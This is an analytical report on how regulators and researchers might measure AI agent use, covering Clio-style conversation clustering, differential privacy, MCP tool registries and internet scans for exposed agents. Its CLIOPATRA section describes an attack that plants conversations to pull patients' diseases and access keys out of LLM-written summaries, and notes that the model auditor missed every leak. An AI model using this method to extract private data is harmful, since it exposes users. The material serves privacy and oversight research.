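The software is Anthropic Insights, known as Clio until August 2026. The 2024 paper *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes how it works. The software first extracts "facets", or attributes, from each conversation. Ordinary code can extract some, such as the number of messages. Claude extracts others, such as the task the user wanted done, and is instructed to leave out private details. For the kettle agent, Claude might describe the task as "reorder kitchen goods at the lowest price".

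The software then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm places a set number of centre points among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. Conversations assigned to the same centre form a cluster.

Next, the software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude then uses a sample of facets from each remaining cluster to write a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit anything private. Finally, Claude audits each summary, scoring it from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details), and the software removes those that score below 3 before analysts see the results.

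Tamkin and colleagues tested the software on 19,476 invented transcripts with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right broad topic category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final output. However, Anthropic warns that nobody has validated the software in the same way for questions about how the model behaved, which would include most questions about autonomy. Cluster sizes are also imprecise, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics but go into only one cluster.

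None of the privacy steps has a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues rely on several, so that one may catch what another misses. Hiding categories below a minimum size can still leak a little information. If a table of 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium, a reader can work out that the suppressed category, high frustration, contains one conversation.

### The CLIOPATRA attack and the Imperial College audit

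*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack designed to defeat all the privacy steps at once. The attacker adds conversations written to land in the same cluster as a patient's chat. These bring the cluster up to the minimum size, so the patient's chat is grouped with the attacker's chats instead of other users' chats, and the published summary can reveal the patient's disease. The researchers attacked a copy of the software on their own machines, using 100 invented medical chats as targets and mixing each with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. They released the study in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted it.

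The study assumes the attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of diseases the target might have. The attacker also knows which models the software uses and its minimum cluster size, can open accounts and add chats, and can read the published summaries. Under these conditions, the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and nearly 100% of the diseases it named were correct.

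The 65% comes from a version of the software that ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the software's instructions, the attack reached enough confidence to name a disease in 17% of cases, and it was right every time. A version that also guessed when confidence was low got 39% right, compared with 22% for a model given only the age, gender and symptom.

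The attack also weakened as the sample grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack recovered the disease from 26% of target chats when the sample contained 1,000 other chats, 8% when it contained 10,000 and 2% when it contained 100,000. Anthropic's pilot used samples of about 250,000, a size the study did not test. A leak affecting 2% of patients would still be serious, particularly since the attacker would know which answers to trust.

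The automated auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries from which Annamalai and colleagues had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its rationale was that age and gender are common facts and that the summaries contained no names, but age and gender are enough to pick out a patient when the attacker already knows them.

They also tried the attack on coding requests, which are closer to the work of agents. They invented 100 requests for apps, each containing a secret access key. With Claude models, an attacker who knew the company's name and the type of app recovered the key in 56% of cases. The requests included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it easier to steal. Still, agents need such keys to use other services, so real transcripts may contain them.

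Anthropic had meanwhile commissioned an audit of the pilot's results. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters it planned to publish, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify someone. The auditors identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. As a result, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

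The Imperial team worked backwards from finished clusters, whereas the CLIOPATRA attacker plants conversations in the data before it is clustered. Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them impractical because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, random sampling would discard most of the planted chats, and staff read the output before release. The target's own conversation would also have to be in the sample. If a study sampled one conversation in 400, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included.

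Annamalai and colleagues reply, in a later version of their paper, that the audit left out the people best placed to carry out the attack. Outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design early enough to add conversations, and they can read the results. The paper also cites reports that malicious actors already send AI services very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic's argument is convincing for a stranger attacking one particular user but weaker for an insider, and the number of insiders will grow if the programme does.

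### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a protection that doesn't depend on detecting planted conversations. It adds random noise to what is published, and limits mathematically how much any one record can affect the result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Let x be a set of records, and let x′ be the same set with one record added or removed. A randomised program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

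Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and it can be zero.

Suppose 12 recorded agent runs moved money without anyone's approval in one month. Before publishing the count, a program adds a random whole number to it. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step. The chance of publishing 14 is 1/12 if the true count is 12, and 1/24 if it is 11.

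A rival who knew about 11 of the runs and suspected that the retailer's kettle agent had made another would learn little from the published figure of 14. One extra run can at most double or halve the probability that the program publishes any given figure, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.69 (e^0.69 ≈ 2). A rival who had thought there was a 50% chance of the extra run could be at most 67% sure of it after seeing the figure. Planting runs would not help, because the noise would remain after the rival subtracted them from the total.

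The noise in this example typically changes the count by about two. That hardly matters for a count of 12,000, but it can hide a count of one. The program publishes zero or less a third of the time when the true count is one, and it publishes one or more just as often when the true count is zero. Each additional statistic weakens the protection. Two such counts from the same records have a combined ε of about 1.39, so an organisation has to divide a fixed privacy budget among everything it wants to publish.

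### How Google's Urania uses it

Urania is Google's differentially private alternative to Clio. Like Clio, it converts conversations into embeddings and clusters them, but its clustering method adds noise to the positions of the centres. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a model takes a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords, and a second model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

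The model that writes the summary therefore never receives a conversation, and a planted chat can influence it only through a few noisy keyword counts. Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a version of Urania with ε set to 25. With Claude models, the attack's precision fell from 100% to 48%, because the noise often put the wrong disease in the summary. With ε at 50, precision was 65%. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that both settings are very weak. Since e^25 is about 72 billion, the formula rules out almost nothing when ε is 25.

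Stronger privacy settings lose a lot of detail. On a public set of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, unprotected copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share was 72% at the loosest setting and 8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. When a model compared the two systems' summaries of individual conversations, it chose Urania's at least 62% of the time, but on a separate scale from 1 to 5 it rated both systems' summaries below 1.4 on average.

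Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images, and published about 800 clusters. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04 with δ at zero, so adding or removing one conversation could change the probability of any published result by only about 4%. With millions of conversations, a provider can evidently protect privacy strongly and still show what people commonly do, such as designing logos or turning photographs into cartoons. But the noise added for privacy prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories.

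Google has also worked on how to trust the company that runs the analysis. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which phones encrypt their data before uploading it, and special hardware releases the keys only to approved programs. Outsiders can inspect the code of those programs and check that the results went through differential privacy. Google uses the system for its Recorder app, among other things. A similar arrangement could let outside researchers, such as those at Stanford or Oxford, confirm that a provider had run the agreed analysis, though Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware can still leak information through timing and memory use.

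### What to protect when one company makes a million calls

The formula protects one record, so the protection users get depends on what counts as a record. Liu et al. and Tucker-Ray et al. define it as one conversation, and Cheu et al. define it as one upload from a device. These definitions are reasonable for someone who occasionally talks to a chatbot, but they give much less protection to a company whose agent runs all day and produces many records.

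The retailer's agent makes about 900 runs a month across its 30 shops. If each run counts as one record and ε is 0.04, removing a single run changes the odds of a result by at most about 4%. But removing all 900 could change them by a factor of up to e^36, or about four quadrillion. The published results could therefore reveal the retailer's activity even though they protect each run. Using a single tool call as the unit would protect the retailer even less, because every run contains many calls.

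The alternative is to protect everything one company does. This requires a cap on how much each company can contribute, because otherwise no finite amount of noise could hide the largest contributions. With the same ε as in the earlier example and a cap of 1,000 calls per company, the noise would typically change a total by about 2,000 calls. That is tolerable in a total of ten million, but a company that made a million calls would be counted as making only 1,000. A cap of a million calls would count that company in full, but the typical error would rise to about two million.

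A regulator could instead ask how many companies use agents for a certain task. Each company adds at most one to the count, so the noise is small, but the count doesn't show how much the companies' agents do. Publishing both the number of companies and a capped total would give a fair picture of ordinary use. Both figures depend on recognising which records belong to the same company. Cheu and colleagues plan to group uploads with an identifier that stays the same for, say, one user over one week. An equivalent for companies would have to handle resold accounts and companies with more than one account.

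A company may not deserve the same protection as a person. Anthropic guards against exposing an organisation's non-public activities, but treats this as a matter of commercial confidentiality, separate from personal privacy. A legislature could reasonably protect a potter whose address appears in a retailer's records while letting a regulator learn that the retailer runs an agent that can spend money.

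### Why the riskiest deployments disappear

Anthropic Insights requires each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations. An agent that makes a million calls for one company may use only one account. If nobody else does similar work, the software drops the agent's cluster or merges it with other small ones under a broader description.

Small deployments may not even be sampled. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an agent that a laboratory runs 200 times has only an 18% chance of appearing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations analysed, or about five conversations. Google's image study discarded every cluster with fewer than 50 members. Anthropic's plan to raise its own minimum cluster size after the Imperial audit will make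 its users safer but rare activities harder to find.

Differential privacy protects a company by limiting how reliably anyone, including a regulator, can detect it in the data. Suppose a regulator wants an alarm that goes off when a company runs a particular dangerous kind of agent, and accepts a false alarm 5% of the time. If the data protect each company with an ε of 0.69 and a δ of zero, the alarm can go off at most 10% of the time when one such company exists, however the data are analyzed.

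Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For its own safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the automated privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace clusters back to accounts. This is how it found a network of accounts generating search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, and the spam operation was visible only in the pattern across accounts.

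A provider can therefore search for unusual deployments in data that it won't publish. Protected statistics should be used to describe ordinary use, and dangerous deployments should be searched for separately, with named officials seeing the results under strict rules. Such searches would expose some innocent people's conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Publishing findings about a single firm would also conflict with Anthropic's statement to customers, in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, that every insight it shares must cover a diverse set of users.

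Both kinds of study would miss many business agents. The pilot excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the kettle agent could not have appeared in it. Anthropic's safety searches covered some API traffic but left out trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that checks for misuse while storing the data in cloud accounts that the customers control. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking, healthcare and government. An outside researcher would probably need each customer's permission to study its agents.

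## Public tool registries: the UK study of 177,000 agent tools

The outside studies of Claude needed Anthropic's consent and left out its business customers, but anyone can study the tools that developers publish for agents. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard introduced in November 2024. A developer who writes a server for a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet can post the code on a public website, and other people can install it for their own agents.

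*How are AI agents used?*, by Merlin Stein of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 to estimate what agents do. The monitor behind the study is part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England, and its main example is agents that make payments.

### What an agent's tools reveal

An agent's tools limit what it can do to the outside world. Stein calls the set of actions an agent can take its "action space". ChatGPT, for example, can open a user's Google Drive only if the user gives it a Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code-running tool with an access key. If the kettle agent had only its stock-checking tool, it could recommend an order but couldn't place one.

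The Drive example also shows how loose this limit can be. An agent with a browser tool can reach almost anything a person can reach on the web, so knowing that an agent has one rules out very little.

The deployer's setup determines how autonomously an agent acts, so the agent's tools do not show this. A count of payment tools therefore measures what agents could do, but not how closely anyone supervises them.

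### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a mark of approval any user can give. Stein then added listings from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and used two popular lists to check that no prominent server was missing. GitHub supplied 16,956 of the servers in the final set. It is a sensible main source because *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that 99% of the servers on four other registries had their code in public GitHub projects.

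The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each project's README, the page where a developer explains what the software does. This step removed documentation, unrelated code and servers that didn't clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers, about 26% of the candidates. Similarly, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) gathered 17,630 entries from several online directories and found that 49.1% were valid. The rest were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable.

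Claude then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, for example by searching Ticketmaster for tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. About half of the tools were for perception, 36% for action and 13% for reasoning. Claude also classified each server as narrow (for example, one that works with a single company's service) or general-purpose (for example, one that controls a whole computer). Finally, it matched each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

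To check these labels, 14 people with master's degrees or PhDs in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, 78% on the broad type of work, and 72% on whether a server was general-purpose. The study measured their agreement with each other using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.7 for perception, reasoning and action, but only about 0.3 for each of the other two. Trained people agreed so little on those two that the categories themselves are probably unclear, which a better model would not fix.

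A listing doesn't show whether anyone uses a tool, so Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, the standard public libraries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about one in five, had such counts, and all the study's usage figures depend on them.

The study can also date tools too early. It collected the README of each older server once, on October 1, 2025, and those of newer servers on February 1, 2026, and it counted each tool from the date its server was created. If a developer created a server in January 2025 and added a payment tool in August, the study would count the tool from January. This makes the early counts too high and the growth since then look slower than it was.

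### What people downloaded, and where

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the early percentages are based on far fewer downloads. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads.

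Stein attributes most of the shift to general-purpose tools such as Microsoft's Playwright, which lets an agent operate a web browser. The general-purpose share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that could act.

The study calculates these shares by counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If the retailer installed a browser server with 20 action tools and a stock checker with one perception tool, the study would record 20 uses of action tools and one use of a perception tool, even if the agent checked the stock every hour and never opened the browser. Software also gets more weight if its developer divides it into more tools.

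Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI the top 13 account for 42.9%. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could affect the results. The company servers show the same trend, but they include Playwright, so they are not much of an independent check. The figures are good evidence that browser and computer control became very popular with people who install these packages, but much weaker evidence that 65% of what agents did in February 2026 was action.

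Stein used internet addresses to locate PyPI downloads of 528 servers with action tools, up to October 2025. In the paper's results section, about half of the downloads came from the United States, 20% from Western Europe, and 5% each from China and Singapore. The US share shouldn't be stated more precisely than "about half", because the paper's conclusion puts it at 57%, without explanation, and a table comparing several studies puts it at 49.7%. The table also puts China's share at 11%, possibly because it covers tools of every kind. The paper gives the number of located downloads as both 11.91 million and 6.73 million.

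The true American share of agent use could be quite different. A Leeds retailer that rents a machine in Virginia would count as American. PyPI's users are mostly Western, and developers who install from a private copy of the library are not counted.

### Servers that can make payments

Stein estimated the stakes of each action tool from an O\*NET survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools matched medium-stakes jobs such as systems administration. High-stakes financial jobs had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted, but this means little because the pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. A job's rating can also overstate a tool's stakes. For example, the medical tools in the study process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

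The payment figures are more direct. Claude graded every server from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Read payment information, such as past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, without paying |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example by a blockchain transfer |

The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The chart's caption describes them as having "any tools for payments", which could include levels 1 and 2, so the number that can move money may be lower. AISI's web summary of *How are AI agents used?* gives slightly different figures, 46 in January 2025 and over 1,200 in January 2026.

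The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period. Although one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, the comparison suggests that payment servers grew about as fast as public tools overall.

The servers' capabilities also seem to have changed. An earlier version of the monitor appeared in December 2025 in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which graded more than 1,000 finance-focused servers published between December 2024 and July 2025. Servers that could carry out transactions made up a growing share of new releases, and that share rose most sharply between June and July. AISI did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed. Stein's later data show a trend towards tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators because such payments are harder to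 reverse and receive less oversight.

The study's 0-to-4 "autonomy" scale measures how powerful the tools are rather than how independently agents use them. For example, a deployer can give an agent a level 4 wallet and still require a person to approve each transfer.

Claude's grading could overcount or undercount payment servers. Human checkers agreed with it 83% of the time, but that figure combines all five levels. Payment servers are only about 8% of the total, so if Claude wrongly added 3% of the other servers to the group, the mistakes would make up a third of the 1,578. On the other hand, Claude's instructions give level 0 to Desktop Commander, which can run any command and control the mouse and keyboard, because it is not focused on payments. An agent using it could log in to a bank's website and pay an invoice. The instructions also treat a poorly documented server as having no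 payment functions.

### What a supervisor could do next

The number of payment servers doesn't measure how much money agents move, and other evidence from 2026 suggests that they moved little. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee saw little evidence that the financial system had adopted advanced AI in ways that would threaten its stability. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to look specifically at agents in payments and markets. In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the payments. She added that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the payments too.

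Many tools can be available but little used, because developers often publish tools before most people adopt them. Stein gives the example of an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. This is only one example, and the study doesn't report how many public tools never caught on. The monitor's advantage is speed. Stein collected the download counts on March 1, 2026 and published them that month, whereas the Bank and the FCA conduct their AI survey of firms every two years.

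A supervisor could use the monitor to decide which companies to question. The supervisor could first install the most downloaded payment servers on a test machine with dummy funds, and check whether they make payments without requiring approval and what spending limits they apply. It could then ask the companies behind them how many payments the servers handle, how large the payments are and how many customers dispute them. Some of these companies, such as makers of cryptocurrency wallets, may fall outside financial regulation. The Bank already meets firms beyond its regulatory reach to learn how financial markets use AI (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

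If the answers show that agents are moving significant sums, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, whether their payments cluster in time or in one market, and whether many agents act alike. Agents that all withdrew deposits on the same news could drain a bank quickly. Supervisors would also need to decide in advance what level of agent activity should prompt them to act.

To track that share, payment firms would have to recognise an agent's payments, which they can't do from ordinary card records. Denton (2025) argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that payment systems could become a practical place to monitor and control agents. A payment monitor would intrude on privacy much more than AISI's tool monitor does, because it would hold records of what people buy. AISI's monitor uses code that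 developers chose to publish and download totals that identify nobody.

### Downloads, runs and missing tools

A download records an installation, and one installation can serve any number of runs. The retailer's agent, which runs 900 times a month, might need only one download if it stays on one permanent machine, but it would need 900 a month if the retailer started a new cloud machine and reinstalled the tools for every run. Automated systems that rebuild and test software after each edit can also download the same package repeatedly.

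Stein therefore relies on shares and trends, and warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Shares can also mislead, because a typical download comes from someone adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. If coding agents get new machines more often than office agents do, downloads will overstate programming's share. Figures from Smithery, which counts uses of its servers, suggest that they do. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of NPM and PyPI downloads.

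Many tools never appear in the data. Firms build private tools for their own systems, and a bank has good reason not to publish tools that move customers' money. People also don't download anything from NPM or PyPI when they switch on a ready-made connector in Claude's chat service or use a remote server, which stays on its maker's machine while agents call it over the internet.

Remote servers are becoming more common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) recorded everything in the official MCP registry on July 14 and August 22, 2026. In those 39 days, the registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135. Servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the total and overtook those available only as a local installation. Two readings don't establish a trend, but a monitor based on downloads would have missed the remote-only servers, which were almost half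 of the registry in August. Stein left this registry out because it was about a tenth the size of Smithery in February. A monitor that kept to its original list of sources would have become outdated within months.

A published server may also not work. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers from the registry that run locally and install through NPM, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 48.8% started and responded correctly. Another 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed to start or connect. Some might have worked on a second attempt, so 48.8% is a minimum. Stein verified servers by reading their descriptions, which can't reveal whether a program is broken, so the 1,578 payment servers probably include some that have never moved money.

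PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) lists 517,973 tools on 32,820 working servers as of July 1, 2026, almost three times as many as Stein's study. The two counts draw on different listings, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. PolicyLayer is also a security company, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high count.

### Inflating the counts on purpose

To impress investors, a toolmaker could run a script that downloads its package once a second. Unless the library filtered them out, this would add 2.6 million downloads in 30 days, almost a fifth of the 14 million in the study's final month. Far fewer would distort a small category such as finance. Stein doesn't report any case of this, but the method has little protection against it.

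The number of servers is also easy to inflate. Developers can use AI coding tools to produce many near-identical servers with little effort, and they can star their own projects, which is enough to pass the study's popularity test. Hiding a server is even easier, because its developer can keep the code private or describe a payment tool so vaguely that a model reading the README doesn't classify it as one.

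### Browsers, skills and tools that agents write themselves

The trend towards general-purpose tools makes the monitor less informative, even when every count is correct. A tool made for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a browser tool can look up a train time, buy household goods or empty a bank account, and the download looks the same in each case. Stein expects tool counts to reveal less about particular industries if the trend continues.

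Stein suggests monitoring skills as well. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with supporting files, that guides an agent through a particular kind of job using the tools it has. A browser tool with a skill for filing tax returns reveals much more about what an agent is doing than the browser tool alone. Skills are also starting to replace some MCP servers. *@skills* (2026) describes how a software company can publish one command-line program and one skill to reach every agent that can run commands on a computer. A monitor that covers only MCP servers would miss agents that connect to the company's software this way.

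Registries of skills have many of the same problems. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about two million skills, with 33,692 added on April 7, 2026 alone, but a skill found both on GitHub and in a marketplace could count twice. An earlier count in *Context Matters* (2026) removed duplicates across marketplaces and found 238,180 skills. It also found that 21,800 skills listed in marketplaces no longer existed in the projects they pointed to. Some marketplaces publish useful evidence of adoption. *Agent Skills* (2026) collected 40,285 skills from one of them, with the number of installations on each agent platform. But *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that one large marketplace publishes stars and another publishes downloads, so researchers cannot combine them into one measure of popularity.

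Stein acknowledges that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. An agent that can run code and has an access key can already write a short script to send a payment, run it once and delete it, and nothing will appear in a registry.

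## Self-hosted and coding agents: internet scans and code repositories

Besides registries, outsiders can search two other public places for traces of agents without a model provider's help. An internet scan can find an agent's control page if the owner has made it reachable online, and a public code project's history may name an agent that helped write the code.

### How a scanner finds an agent

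A machine that offers a service on the internet has a numerical address, and its programs wait for connections at numbered ports. Companies such as Censys and Shodan contact one address after another, record which ports respond, and store the replies, including web page titles. Their customers can search these replies.

In January 2026, this method found OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's own machine and can handle email, calendars and food orders. The user controls it through a web page that, by default, only that machine can open, but some users made the page public. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such public pages on January 31, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", which came from the project's two earlier names. This search would miss any installation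 whose page title changed when the project was renamed.

A more careful method is to send a message that only the right software can answer. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two scan databases for text typical of MCP servers and found 28,715 candidates. They then used their own program to send each candidate the greeting an agent uses to open a connection to an MCP server. Only 7,973 gave a valid reply, so a count based on the database search alone would have been more than three times as high. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers that replied by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

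### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations in early 2026 range from about 20,000 to half a million, partly because researchers count different things. One address can host several installations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, a security company, found 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses. One service can also appear at several addresses. Zhou and colleagues had already removed repeated combinations of address and port, but 387 of the 1,118 servers they examined closely were still redundant.

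The total also depends on how long the count lasts. Machines come and go quickly, so a total for two weeks can be much higher than the number online on any one day. Cruz, writing for the security company Bitsight in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 installations over 13 days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 working MCP servers in one scan in July 2026 and 296 in another three days later, by which time 193 of the original 464 had disappeared.

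The largest gap between OpenClaw counts probably comes from how strictly each search identifies the software. In late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live search of Censys data during an interview and announced "almost half a million" installations, up from 230,000 a week before, according to Claw Times. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats the figure. But *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live installations on March 31 by checking how the software responded. Both numbers come from Censys data within days of each other, so a change in OpenClaw's popularity is unlikely to explain the difference, and the lower figure deserves more trust.

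Sudden jumps in the counts are also suspect. On February 12, SecurityScorecard's count passed 135,000. In *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, Constantinescu (2026) took this as a sign of alarming growth, but the article also notes that lower counts had come out the same day. Scanners finding machines that were already online would explain the difference better than 100,000 new installations would.

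Honeypots can also inflate a count. Security researchers set up these machines to imitate vulnerable software and record attacks, and a scanner that checks only a page title will count a good one as real software. The Shadowserver Foundation uses both honeypots and scans to study agents built for hacking. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 kinds of such software, and *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the scans found about 4,200 instances.

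Scans miss installations behind firewalls, which causes a much larger error in the other direction. Home routers and company networks usually block incoming connections, and OpenClaw's default settings hide it even without a firewall. Many users reportedly reach their assistant through a tunnel, a private route that leaves no public page, and Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many. Censys found that at least 30% of the visible installations ran on Alibaba's cloud, but suspected that this partly reflected which machines a scanner can see.

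### What a scan cannot tell, and when it becomes intrusion

A count of exposed agents measures how many owners left a page open to the internet, so it can fall while use grows. CyberDesserts attributes the drop since February partly to security warnings and to owners who changed their settings. Those owners may still use OpenClaw as much as before.

Broader counts also include software that isn't an agent. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports from Censys data that exposed AI-related systems increased 63% in nine months. The news site ClawBeat, in an AI-generated summary of the article, gives the total as nearly 268,000. Almost 114,000 of these ran n8n, a general program for automating office workflows, and over 54,000 were OpenClaw control panels.

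A publicly reachable page also doesn't show what the agent does. Most of the OpenClaw pages that Censys found required a token, a kind of password, so a scanner could not tell how many emails the assistant had answered or whether anyone had approved the replies. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes the immediate risk as access and exposed infrastructure, not autonomy, and the scans can measure only the first two.

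To learn more, a researcher has to access the servers themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the live MCP servers offered their tools to anyone, without a password or key. Most of those they examined at random were tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let any visitor retrieve over 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported the fault to the company.

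Reading a page title is much like an ordinary web visit, but calling a tool can retrieve someone's private data. Computer-misuse laws, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, generally depend on whether the access was authorised, and a missing password may not count as permission. A regulator could reduce its legal risk by stopping at the greeting, or ask the legislature for an explicit power to look further.

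Owners can easily hide an agent from scans by changing its page title or moving it behind a tunnel, and anyone who wants a higher count can easily set up decoys. Most of the companies that publish these counts sell security services, so they benefit commercially from large numbers.

### Four kinds of evidence in public code

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, which stores every saved change, or commit, with its author, date and a short message. Contributors can propose changes in a pull request, which the project's owners accept or reject. Coding agents also make commits and pull requests, and many put their names on them.

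*How are AI agents used?* searched for such signatures in the repositories of its public MCP servers, to see how many developers had built them with AI help. Stein looked for four kinds of evidence:

- a co-author line in a commit message, crediting an agent such as Claude Code
- a configuration file with settings or instructions for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules
- a commit or pull request from an agent's own bot account, such as Copilot's
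- an explicit mention of an agent in a commit message or pull request, such as "@codex"

Any one of these signs was enough to count a server as AI-assisted. For the trend over time, Stein counted only signs from a project's first 30 days, to avoid including servers written by hand whose developers started using an agent later. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

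Stein considers these figures too low because they include only labelled help. But better labelling probably explains part of the rise. Claude Code, which signs its commits unless the user turns this off, was released as a preview in February 2025, a month after the series begins. A developer who pasted code from a chatbot in January 2025 would not be counted, but usually would be if they were using Claude Code a year later. Explicit mentions could also make the figures too high, because MCP servers exist to serve agents. "Fix connection to Claude" may describe what the server is for rather than who wrote it.

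### How many projects use coding agents

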